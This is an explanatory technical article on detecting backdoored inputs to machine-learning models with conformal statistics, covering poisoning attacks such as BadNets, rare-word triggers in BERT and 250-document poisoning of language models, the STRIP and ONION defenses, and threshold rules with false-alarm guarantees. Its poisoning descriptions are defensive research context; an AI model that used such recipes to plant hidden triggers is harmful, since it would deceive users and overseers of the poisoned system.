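# Conformal backdoor detection: testing a query's latent representation against clean validation data

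## What does a defender face when a model may contain a backdoor?

Conformal backdoor detection screens the inputs of a machine-learning model that may contain a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when an input carries a trigger, such as a patch of pixels, a phrase or some subtler feature. An input the model receives in use is called a query, and it is triggered if it carries the trigger and clean otherwise. The defender scores each query by how unusual the model's internal activations are, compares that score with the scores of a small set of trusted examples, and flags the query if its score is too high by comparison. The method takes its name from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that attaches error rates to the outputs of black-box models without assuming a particular distribution for the data.

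Attackers mostly plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training data. The standard demonstration came from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) in *BadNets*. They copied some images from a dataset of 8,612 US traffic sign images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign in each copy, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained a network on the originals and the copies together. Because training pushes a network to fit all its examples, it learned both to read traffic signs and to treat a yellow square as indicating a speed limit. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

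A buyer who tests such a network on ordinary photographs will find little wrong. Average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but the buyer has no unpoisoned network to compare with, and a test set without yellow squares never triggers the backdoor. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the backdoor raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

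The same method works on text. An attacker inserts a rare, meaningless word such as "cf" or "mn" into some film reviews and relabels those reviews with a chosen sentiment. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used this method to poison BERT, a widely used language model, on SST-2, a collection of review sentences. The poisoned model gave the attacker's label to every test sentence containing the trigger, and its accuracy on clean sentences was 90.9%, compared with 92.2% without poisoning.

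An attacker poisons a generative language model by writing the unwanted continuation directly into a training document, since there is no class label to switch. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built such documents from normal text, a trigger and random tokens. With 250 of them in the training data, models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters all learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise; 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) compared poisoned models with clean ones through several stages of training and found matching capabilities at each stage. On its main test of ordinary prompts, no poisoned model produced the attacker's payload once post-training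 had begun.

### Who controls what

This setting follows *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The attacker controls training. The model trains on clean pairs (x, y) and poisoned pairs (η₁(x), η₂(y)), where η₁ alters the input and η₂ changes the label, by default to the same target label for every input. The attacker wants the model to return that target label on altered inputs as often as possible, while keeping accuracy on clean data within a set margin of what a clean model would achieve. Once the model is in use, the attacker has no access to the serving system and cannot swap the model or switch off the detector. The attacker can still submit altered inputs, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.

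The defender has a fixed, trained model and may run any input through it but may not modify it. The defender can also see each input's latent representation, the vector of internal activations that the model computes on the way to its output. Xian and colleagues take this vector from near the end of the network. For image classifiers they use the pooling layer directly after the convolutional layers, and for BERT they use the vector at the special marker that starts every text. The defender also has a clean validation set of n trusted examples without triggers, which serves as the reference for normal behaviour. Xian and colleagues set n to 1,000 by default, far fewer than the number of training examples, and assume that the validation examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the clean training data. This assumption is hard to satisfy for a defender who has never seen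 the training data.

The defender also lacks the trigger and any example of a triggered query. Guessing the trigger is generally hopeless, since it can have any shape, size or position and need not be an addition to the input. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "semantic" backdoors, in which the trigger is an ordinary feature of a photograph, such as a red car.

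Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from nearly the same position as Xian and colleagues. The defender has a trained model and a small trusted set, but doesn't know the training data or what kind of anomaly to expect. Their method needs the model's parameters, whereas Xian and colleagues' method needs only its latent representations. This position is also common commercially. Organisations obtain models from vendors and open repositories, as Reese and colleagues point out, and often know little or nothing about the data used to train them.

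The defender has only clean examples and does not know what triggered queries look like, so they cannot test whether a query resembles one. Xian and colleagues state the problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that some measurement of the query has the same distribution as that measurement on clean data, and the alternative is that it does not. A flag means only that the query is unusual, so the test can also flag unusual queries that contain no trigger.

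Looking inside the model can help a defender because a small trigger in the input can cause a conspicuous change in the activations. In the poisoned traffic-sign network, where the trigger was a small yellow square, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active if and only if the trigger was present. The other neurons in that layer were unaffected.

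### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The defender needs a score function that maps each query's latent representation, a vector of activations, to one number. Here, a higher score means a more unusual query. The defender also picks a threshold and flags every query whose score exceeds it.

The false alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of clean queries that the detector flags. The defender wants to keep it at or below a chosen level, α. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate (TPR) or power, is the share of triggered queries that the detector flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. Small differences in the false alarm rate matter because nearly all traffic is clean. On a service with 100,000 clean queries a day, a 1% rate means 1,000 needless interruptions.

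Researchers often report a third figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered query scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The AUROC does not depend on any threshold, so it is convenient for comparing score functions, but it can be misleading as a predictor of performance in use. For example, one detector might score 90% of triggered queries above every clean query and the other 10% below every clean query, while another scores every triggered query just above 90% of the clean ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but with false alarms capped at 1%, the first catches 90% of triggered queries and the second catches none.

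### Training sets, models and queries

Researchers use "backdoor detection" for three jobs. One is cleaning a training set, which means finding the poisoned examples, removing them and training a new model on the rest. The defender has the whole dataset, including the poisoned examples, and can look for ways in which they differ from their neighbours. Xian and colleagues note that this job is also evaluated differently, by how well the retrained model classifies clean data and resists the attack.

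Judging a whole model means deciding once whether it contains a backdoor, usually before anyone deploys it. This was the main task of TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its teams looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights or worked backwards to reconstruct a trigger. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis was much less effective on large models, and that methods built for images often failed on language. With language models, a defender can also let the suspect model generate text freely in the hope that it will reveal its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor tied to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 free generations had anything to do with it.

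Conformal backdoor detection flags individual queries while the model is running, so the defender need not first settle whether the model has a backdoor. If it has none, the drawbacks are the added computation and the false alarms. Reese and colleagues call this kind of defence "sample rejection" and class it as a way of mitigating backdoors, alongside attempts to repair the model. They regard removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model as an unsolved problem, which is a fair argument for also screening the model's inputs.

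### STRIP and ONION

Two examples of backdoor detection before conformal methods are an image detector and a text detector, both of which check individual queries.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, exploited the very strength of a typical trigger, namely that it works on any image. Their detector makes, say, 100 copies of the incoming image and blends each with a different clean image from a held-out set. If the incoming image is clean, the blending scrambles it and the model's predictions vary. If it carries the trigger, the predictions tend to stay on the attacker's target class. In one demonstration a triggered "8", blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, came out as the attacker's "7" every time. The measure of variation is entropy. For each blended copy the detector computes

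H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i, and then averages over the copies. A low average marks the query as triggered.

With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, STRIP missed no triggered queries in four of five combinations of dataset and trigger, and 1.85% in the fifth. The 1% was a target, and meeting it depended on the entropies of clean images following a normal distribution, as Gao and colleagues assumed. They estimated the distribution's mean and standard deviation and set the threshold from its lower tail. For one trigger on handwritten digits, the mean was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074. The threshold for a 0.05% false alarm rate would then be more than three standard deviations below the mean, which is below zero. Entropy cannot be negative, so a detector with that threshold would never flag anything. The researchers noticed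 this and left the setting out of their evaluation. The case shows the assumption failing in the lower tail, where a defender who wants few false alarms has to set the threshold.

STRIP also depends on the trigger overriding the rest of the image. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that it appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes of image. Xian and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its AUROC was 1.0 for the BadNets attack but 0.39, worse than chance, for WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the image.

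ONION, the text defence of Qi and colleagues, looks for words that do not belong. It uses a separate language model, GPT-2, to compute the perplexity of a sentence, a measure of how poorly the language model predicts the text. It then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity again. If p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and pᵢ the perplexity without word i, the word's suspicion score is

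fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.

A stray "mn" makes a sentence much harder to predict, so deleting it produces a large drop in perplexity. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the model. Against the rare-word trigger on SST-2, this cut the attack's success rate on BERT from 100% to 38% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. It was less effective when the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, which still succeeded about three times in four. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that some newer triggers still worked 98% to 100% of the time after ONION had edited the text.

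ONION edits queries rather than flagging them, though later researchers adapted it for detection. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), for instance, uses a large change in perplexity as an anomaly score for the whole text. Qi and colleagues set ONION's threshold as low as they could without hurting the model's accuracy on a validation set. This is sensible if the only harm is a lost word, but it doesn't measure how many clean sentences are affected. On SST-2, 71.2% of clean sentences lost no word, so a detector that raised an alarm at every deletion would flag nearly 29% of clean sentences, too many to be usable.

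Neither method came with a bound on false alarms that holds for every distribution of clean data. The two also lacked a common formulation, since deleting a word has no equivalent for pixels and sentences can't be blended as photographs can. Gao and colleagues suggested replacing words at random instead, but did not test it. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that defences designed for classifiers struggle with the vast output space of a generative language model, and that detectors which run the model many times per query are too slow for it.

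Xian and colleagues proposed a common form for all such detectors. The defender chooses a transformation T of the query x, a score function s and a threshold τ, and flags the query when s(T(x)) ≥ τ. The defender tries to maximize the detection rate while keeping the false alarm rate at or below α, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson paradigm. T(x) could be the model's prediction, but a latent representation can be used with more kinds of model, since image classifiers and language models both compute one. On that basis, they built CBD-SCM, which provided the missing bound.

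## How does a clean validation set yield a bound on false alarms?

The bound comes from ranking scores. If a defender sorts the scores of the clean validation examples together with the score of a new clean query, the query is equally likely to land in any position. A defender who flags only queries that land in the top 5% of positions will therefore flag about 5% of clean queries, whatever the model, the score function or the shape of the score distribution. STRIP, by contrast, relies on normally distributed entropies to set its threshold. It is harder to determine how close the rate will be to 5% for one defender with one validation set, and how many validation examples are needed.

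### Two hypotheses about a query

Xian and colleagues write their hypotheses in terms of a transformation T, which in their own detector turns a query x into its latent representation. Let S stand for a random draw from the clean distribution, and let ~ mean "has the same distribution as". Then

H₀: T(x) ~ T(S)

H₁: T(x) ≁ T(S).

H₁ covers any query from outside the clean distribution. If the validation set contains only traffic signs photographed on clear days, H₁ includes a sign photographed in fog as well as a sign with a yellow square. Some clean queries will also exceed the threshold by chance. If one query in 10,000 carries a trigger, a detector that catches every triggered query at a 1% false alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms for each triggered query it catches.

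Proving a detection rate requires assumptions about triggered queries, which the defender has never seen. The score function and threshold define a flagged region in the space of latent representations. The defender can use the validation set to estimate how often clean queries fall in that region, but not how often triggered queries do. If a trigger moves every representation into the middle of the clean data, the detection rate is zero. If triggered representations have exactly the clean distribution, the detector does no better than flagging queries at random, because its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

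Researchers have proved general versions of this for out-of-distribution detection, which aims to spot inputs unlike those a model was trained on. A "no free lunch" theorem in *GradPCA* (2025) states that for any detector and any fixed distribution of normal inputs, there is some other distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing. Extra assumptions can help. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), for example, constructs detectors for cases where a minimum distance separates unusual inputs from normal ones. But an attacker who controls training has a strong incentive to shrink that distance, so a defender against backdoors can't simply assume such a minimum exists.

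Whether the test can detect triggered queries also depends on the choice of T. Suppose T returns only the predicted label. In the traffic-sign example, a stop sign with the trigger yields "speed limit", and so do thousands of ordinary speed-limit signs. H₁ is true, because triggered queries always yield that label and clean ones only sometimes do, but no test could recognise a triggered query from its label alone. The latent representation retains more information about the input, which may help the test distinguish triggered queries from clean ones with the same label.

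### Ranking a query among clean examples

The rank argument assumes only exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines random variables S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable but not independent, since an ace dealt first makes an ace less likely later.

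Here S₁, …, Sₙ are the scores of the validation examples and Sₙ₊₁ is the score of the query. These scores are exchangeable if the query comes from the same source as the validation examples and the score function treats all n + 1 examples alike. The simplest way to ensure equal treatment is to fix the score function before looking at the validation set. The Mahalanobis score in CBD-SCM does not treat the examples alike, because it takes its mean and covariance from the validation examples.

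The conformal p-value of the query is

p = (1 + number of validation scores at least as high as Sₙ₊₁) / (n + 1).

A small p-value means that few clean examples look as unusual as the query. The defender flags the query when p ≤ α.

The proof that this keeps false alarms at or below α takes a few lines. Suppose the query is clean and no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, the query's score is equally likely to be the highest of the n + 1, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. Call its position from the top R. Then p = R/(n + 1), so p ≤ α exactly when R ≤ α(n + 1). The number of positions that satisfy this is α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number, written ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. Each position has probability 1/(n + 1), so

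P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Ties don't break the bound, because the p-value counts every validation score equal to the query's as "at least as high", so a tie can only make p larger and a flag less likely. Rounding down lowers the average false alarm rate only slightly. A derivation in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) implies that, when there are no ties, the average rate falls short of α by less than 1/(n + 1).

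Suppose the nine validation scores are 1.2, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8, 3.1, 3.6, 4.0, 4.7 and 6.5. If a query scores 5.2, one validation score, 6.5, is at least as high, so p = (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, and at α = 0.1 the defender lets the query through. A query scoring 7.0 would have p = (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1, and the defender would flag it. With nine validation scores, a flag at α = 0.1 requires a score above all nine, and a clean query has a one in ten chance of being the highest of the ten.

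The toy case also shows why the formula adds one. Without the added one, the query scoring 7.0 would have a p-value of 0/9 = 0, and the defender would flag it at any α, even though one clean query in ten scores higher than all nine validation examples. With it, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). For nine examples that minimum is 0.1, so a 5% test could never flag a query. A 5% test needs at least 19 validation examples, and a 1% test needs at least 99.

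Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory behind this argument in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), the first book on conformal prediction. For each possible label of a new example, a conformal predictor computes a p-value for the example with that label attached, then returns the labels whose p-values exceed a chosen level. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, credits the book with the proof that the returned set misses the true label with probability at most that level, and calls the result "almost obvious". Testing for outliers is simpler than prediction because it involves no labels and only checks whether a new example belongs with the old ones. Several groups had used conformal p-values for outliers before Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, worked out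 what happens when a user tests many examples against one reference set.

### An unlucky validation set

The probability in the rank argument is taken over random draws of both the validation set and the query, so the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible validation sets. If a thousand defenders each drew their own validation set and tested one clean query, about a fraction α of them would raise a false alarm. But a real defender draws one validation set and tests millions of queries against it. If the examples in that set happen to have unusually low anomaly scores, the threshold will be too low for all of those queries.

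With only nine validation examples, a defender's true false alarm rate can be well above the target. At α = 0.1, the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. The true rate exceeds 10% if all nine examples fall in the lower 90% of the clean distribution, which has probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. By the same reasoning, it exceeds 20% for about 13% of defenders (0.8⁹), even though the average over all defenders is exactly 10%, as the guarantee requires.

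If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, the false alarm rate of a defender who flags at p ≤ α follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋. Bates and colleagues take this result from Vovk. It holds because the share of the clean distribution above a randomly drawn clean score is uniform between 0 and 1, so the share above the ℓ-th highest validation score has the same distribution as the ℓ-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of this Beta distribution. The tail determines how often a defender draws an unfavourable validation set.

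The relative spread of the false alarm rate is roughly 1/√(nα), so it grows as the target α gets stricter. With 1,000 examples and a 1% target, the threshold depends heavily on chance because the ten highest validation scores determine it. The Beta formula then gives about a 7% chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5%. If it does, the service with 100,000 clean queries a day would raise more than 1,500 false alarms every day instead of 1,000, and the defender could not tell from the validation data. Bates and colleagues note that a rate above 1.5% remains quite possible even with 1,600 examples.

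Setting the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the clean validation scores exceed often gives a true false alarm rate above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 examples from a standard normal distribution, which correspond to clean scores here. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false alarm rate of 5% or less. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages over several splits of the data, did no better.

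The remedy is a calibration-conditional guarantee. Let D be the validation set and FPR(D) the probability that the detector flags a new clean query, given that set. The defender picks a small failure probability δ and requires that

P(FPR(D) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

FPR(D) is a probability over future queries, while the outer P is over the draw of the validation set. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of defenders get a threshold that keeps their own false alarm rate at or below 5%.

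The conditional guarantee needs more than exchangeability. Suppose someone has ten clean examples, gives the defender nine at random and later submits the tenth as the query. The ten scores are exchangeable, so the marginal guarantee holds and the chance of a false alarm at α = 0.1 is one in ten. But the nine examples determine which one is left to be the query, so the false alarm rate conditional on them is either 0% or 100%. It is 100% with probability 0.1, so the conditional guarantee fails for any δ below 0.1. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that this guarantee needs the validation quantiles to be close to the true ones, which independent draws from one distribution ensure but exchangeability alone does not.

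### The threshold algorithm

Conformal backdoor detection, as Xian and colleagues define it, provides a calibration-conditional guarantee. Its main tool is the empirical distribution function F̂, where F̂(s) is the share of validation scores at or below s. The true distribution function F gives the corresponding share for the whole clean distribution. The defender chooses a score function, a target α and a failure probability δ, and then takes these steps:

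1. Compute the score of each of the n validation examples.
2. Compute the margin ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).
3. Set the threshold λ where F̂(λ) = 1 − α + ε. If F̂ skips that value, the safe choice is the lowest validation score at which F̂ exceeds it.
4. If ε > α, so that the required share would be more than 100%, use the highest validation score as the threshold instead.
5. Flag every query whose score exceeds the threshold.

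The defender carries out all but the last step once. After that, testing a query takes one score and one comparison.

If the defender knew F, the right threshold would be the point where F equals 1 − α, since exactly a fraction α of clean queries would then score higher. The defender knows only F̂, which may run above F in places. The margin ε guards against this. Its size comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, a classical result about how closely an empirical distribution function follows the true one. For n independent draws from a distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ,

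F̂(s) − ε ≤ F(s) ≤ F̂(s) + ε for every s at once.

The bound must hold for every s at once because the defender picks the threshold λ after looking at the validation scores. A bound that held only for a threshold chosen beforehand would not apply to λ.

The rest of the proof is one line of algebra. The false alarm rate is the share of clean queries with scores above λ, which is 1 − F(λ). Whenever the DKW inequality holds,

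1 − F(λ) ≤ 1 − (F̂(λ) − ε) = 1 − (1 − α + ε − ε) = α.

The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so the bound on false alarms does too. Xian and colleagues state this as a theorem for any score function whose scores on clean data are independent, identically distributed and continuous, provided that α > ε. The proof does not depend on the attack, the type of model or the quality of the score, so even a function that returned random numbers would satisfy the theorem, though it would detect nothing.

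### What the margin costs

With the default of 1,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69, and ε = √(3.69/2,000) ≈ 0.043. A defender who will tolerate 5% false alarms must therefore set the threshold where F̂ is about 0.993, so that only seven of the 1,000 validation scores lie above it. The average false alarm rate at that threshold is 0.8%, less than a sixth of the 5% allowed.

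Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also makes the detector miss more triggered queries. Suppose, for illustration, that clean scores follow a standard normal distribution and that triggered scores are shifted upwards by two standard deviations. A threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores would catch about 64% of triggered queries, whereas one at the 99.3rd percentile would catch about 32%. If the two groups of scores lie far apart, the higher threshold misses almost no additional triggered queries. It misses more when the scores overlap, which is the situation a careful attacker tries to create.

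Stricter targets require many more clean examples. The theorem requires ε < α, so n must exceed ln(2/δ)/(2α²). Because α is squared, cutting the target tenfold multiplies the required number of examples by a hundred. At δ = 0.05, a 5% target requires at least 738 examples and a 1% target requires at least 18,445, which a defender who relies on a small trusted set is unlikely to have.

Much of this slack comes from the DKW inequality rather than from the problem itself. The inequality applies one margin to all scores simultaneously, so that margin must be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where F̂ fluctuates most. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation of F̂ is about 1.6 percentage points at the median, 0.7 at the 95th percentile and 0.3 at the 99th. A backdoor detector uses only the upper tail, where this margin is wider than necessary.

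The inequality also gives a wider margin than the proof needs, because it bounds the error in both directions and the proof uses only the side that limits how far F̂ can exceed F. For a single target chosen in advance, Vovk had already proved a one-sided version with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ). At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that reduces the margin from 0.043 to 0.039, and the requirement for a 1% target falls from 18,445 examples to 14,979. The improvement is small because the margin still has the same width everywhere.

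### An exact threshold from counting

The exact approach is to count. Suppose the defender uses the k-th lowest validation score as the threshold. Let q be the true (1 − α) quantile, the point that a fraction α of clean scores exceed. The false alarm rate is above α only if the threshold lies below q, and for that to happen at least k of the n validation scores must lie below q. Each does so independently with probability 1 − α, so their number follows a binomial distribution, the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The probability of a bad threshold is then

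v(k) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of n. The defender takes the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ.

Tong and colleagues published this rule as an algorithm for any classifier that produces a score. They proved that v(k) bounds the probability of a bad threshold for every distribution and equals it when scores are continuous. In their simulation, the rule kept the true false alarm rate within the 5% target in at least 95% of the datasets, while the naive threshold did so in about half. Vovk gives an equivalent bound for conformal predictors and traces both of his bounds to the statistical theory of tolerance regions, which are built to contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. The result therefore long predates conformal backdoor detection. Xian and colleagues cite the paper by Tong and colleagues in their proofs,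 but for a different result.

For n = 1,000 and α = δ = 0.05, the rule gives k = 962. The threshold falls near the 96.2nd percentile, with 38 validation scores above it instead of seven, and the average false alarm rate is 3.9%. In the illustration with normal scores, the detection rate rises from about 32% to about 59%. The guarantee is still at most 5% false alarms with at least 95% confidence, and it requires no stronger assumptions.

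The gain in sample size is larger still. The strictest available choice is k = n, the highest validation score, for which the formula reduces to

v(n) = (1 − α)ⁿ.

If (1 − α)ⁿ exceeds δ, no validation score can serve as the threshold. The smallest workable n is ln δ/ln(1 − α), rounded up. With δ = 0.05, a 5% false-alarm target needs 59 examples, and a 1% target needs 299, about one sixtieth of what the DKW version requires. The requirement grows in proportion to 1/α rather than 1/α², so a 0.1% target needs 2,995 examples, ten times as many as a 1% target.

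### The fallback to the highest score

In step 4 of the algorithm, Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the highest validation score when ε > α. Their theorem requires α > ε, so their paper gives no guarantee for this case. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula for v(n) implies that every target α below 4.3% falls into this case, including the 1% that a busy service might want.

For a 1% target with 1,000 examples, the fallback is safe, because the probability that its false alarm rate exceeds 1% is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004, far below the 0.05 the defender allowed. It is stricter than necessary, with an average false alarm rate of 0.1%, while the binomial rule would use the 996th lowest score and average 0.5%. The fallback threshold also does not depend on the target, so it is the same for 4% as for 1%.

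With fewer examples the fallback can fail. At n = 100, a threshold at the highest score has a false alarm rate above 1% with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The probability is about the same for a defender with 1,000 examples and a 0.1% target. For a 1% target and δ = 0.05, the fallback needs at least 299 examples to meet the guarantee, and the algorithm doesn't warn the defender if there are fewer. The defender can check by hand whether (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ. If it isn't, they have to collect more clean examples or accept a higher α or δ, as Tong and colleagues advise.

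### p-values that hold at every level

The binomial rule's guarantee covers only one threshold, for one target α that the defender must fix before looking at the data. A defender may prefer to give each query a p-value, pass it to an analyst and decide later how strict to be. Procedures that combine evidence from many queries also use p-values. Both uses require a guarantee that holds for all values of α simultaneously.

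Bates and colleagues constructed calibration-conditional p-values for this purpose. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the validation set, such a p-value satisfies

P(p ≤ t given D) ≤ t for all t between 0 and 1 at once,

for a clean query. The defender first computes the ordinary conformal p-value and then replaces it with a somewhat larger number from a table that depends only on n and δ.

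Suppose the ordinary p-value is i/(n + 1). Then i − 1 validation scores are at least as high as the query's, and the i-th highest validation score is lower. The ideal p-value is the true share of clean scores at least as high as the query's, so it is no larger than the share above the i-th highest validation score. For continuous scores, this second share behaves like the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers, whatever the score distribution. Suppose the defender has a table of numbers b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n uniform numbers is at most bᵢ for every i simultaneously. Then bᵢ can safely replace i/(n + 1).

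Many sequences of bᵢ meet this condition, and they differ in how much they raise small and large p-values. The DKW inequality yields one that adds the same margin to every p-value. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.04, so a defender could never flag anything at the 1% level. Bates and colleagues prefer a sequence based on a generalised form of the Simes inequality, a result from multiple testing. This sequence is most precise for small p-values, the only ones that lead to flags. With the same n and δ, it raises 0.001 to 0.0046 and 0.025 to 0.0377.

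The Simes sequence remains conservative for moderate p-values, however large n becomes. In the version that Bates and colleagues recommend, a test at level α is always at least as strict as an ordinary conformal test at about three quarters of α. They therefore offer another version that takes the smaller of two values for each p-value, one from the Simes sequence and one from a large-sample approximation, and uses simulated uniform numbers to tune the combination until it holds with probability 1 − δ. The simulation takes a few seconds on a personal computer for n up to 10,000.

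The table below shows four rules applied to 1,000 validation examples with δ = 0.05. Thresholds are given as ranks among the validation scores, counted from the lowest, and percentages are average false alarm rates for continuous scores.

| Rule | False alarm guarantee | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal p-value | on average over validation sets | 951st (5.0%) | 991st (1.0%) |
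| Binomial threshold | for this validation set, at one level | 962nd (3.9%) | 996th (0.5%) |
| Simes-adjusted p-value | for this validation set, at all levels | 969th (3.2%) | 998th (0.3%) |
| DKW threshold with fallback | for this validation set; theorem covers only α > ε | 993rd (0.8%) | 1,000th (0.1%) |

Replacing the average guarantee with one for the defender's own validation set reduces the permitted false alarms by about a fifth at a 5% target and by half at a 1% target. Extending the guarantee to all levels reduces them somewhat further. The DKW threshold reduces them by far the most, but its guarantee on false alarms is no stronger than the binomial rule's, so a defender with a fixed target has little reason to use it.

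These stricter thresholds reduce detection less when the outliers are easier to tell apart from normal examples. Bates and colleagues compared ordinary and calibration-conditional p-values on seven standard datasets for outlier detection, with δ = 0.1 and a procedure that limits the share of normal examples among those flagged. The average share of outliers detected fell from 98.1% to 98.0% on the Shuttle dataset, where outliers were easy to spot, from 67.9% to 61.1% on credit card fraud, and from 41.7% to 9.6% on a dataset of digits.

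Statisticians are still working to reduce this loss of detection power. *Beyond Validity* (2026) confirms that calibration-conditional adjustments can reduce the number of anomalies a test finds. It adds that a conditional guarantee for each p-value does not by itself limit the share of false alarms among the flagged queries in a batch. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives a new construction of the bᵢ that is often tighter for small p-values, so a defender can flag more queries under the same guarantee.

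## What should the detector measure in the latent space?

The bound on false alarms holds for any score function, so the defender can choose a score purely for its detection rate. If the defender knew how both clean and triggered queries were distributed, one choice would be at least as good as every other. Let p₀(x) be the density of clean queries at x and p₁(x) the density of triggered ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, concerns the likelihood ratio

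p₁(x) / p₀(x).

If a detector flags x when this ratio exceeds a threshold, and the threshold is set so that the false alarm rate equals α, then no other detector with a false alarm rate of at most α catches more triggered queries.

Suppose one region of the latent space contains 1% of clean queries and 50% of triggered ones, and another contains 4% of clean queries and 40% of triggered ones. Flagging the first region adds 50 percentage points of detection for each point of false alarms, while flagging the second adds only 10. A defender who can tolerate a 1% false alarm rate should flag the first region, and one who can tolerate 5% should flag both. The likelihood ratio ranks every point in the space by this tradeoff between detection and false alarms. Only the ranking matters, so any increasing function of the ratio, such as its logarithm, is an equally good score.

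Without triggered queries, a defender cannot estimate p₁. Xian and colleagues therefore asked whether the model itself might reveal the trigger.

### Can the model reveal the trigger?

They analysed an idealised case. Clean inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ. The attacker's linear classifier has weight vector θ and assigns an input x to the target class when θᵀx > 0. The trigger adds the same vector γ to every input. The defender knows γ's length, c, but not its direction.

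For a triggered input, θᵀ(x + γ) is Gaussian with mean θᵀγ and variance θᵀΣθ. The attack therefore succeeds with probability

Φ(θᵀγ / √(θᵀΣθ)),

where Φ is the distribution function of a standard normal variable. The trigger affects only the numerator. Among vectors of length c, the numerator is largest when γ points in the same direction as θ, so the best trigger for this classifier is unique:

γ* = cθ/‖θ‖.

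A defender who has the model knows θ and can compute γ*. Triggered inputs then have a known distribution too, a Gaussian with mean γ* and covariance Σ, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma supplies the optimal score. Xian and colleagues write it as the exponential of

xᵀΣ⁻¹x − (x − γ*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − γ*).

The first term is the query's squared distance from the clean mean and the second is its squared distance from the triggered mean, both measured relative to the spread of the data. A high score means the query lies closer to the triggered mean.

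The weak point is that the theorem gives the best trigger for a classifier that is already trained, but an attacker may well choose the trigger first and train afterwards, as Gu and colleagues did with their yellow square. The trigger then may not be the best one for the resulting model, and θ may not point towards it.

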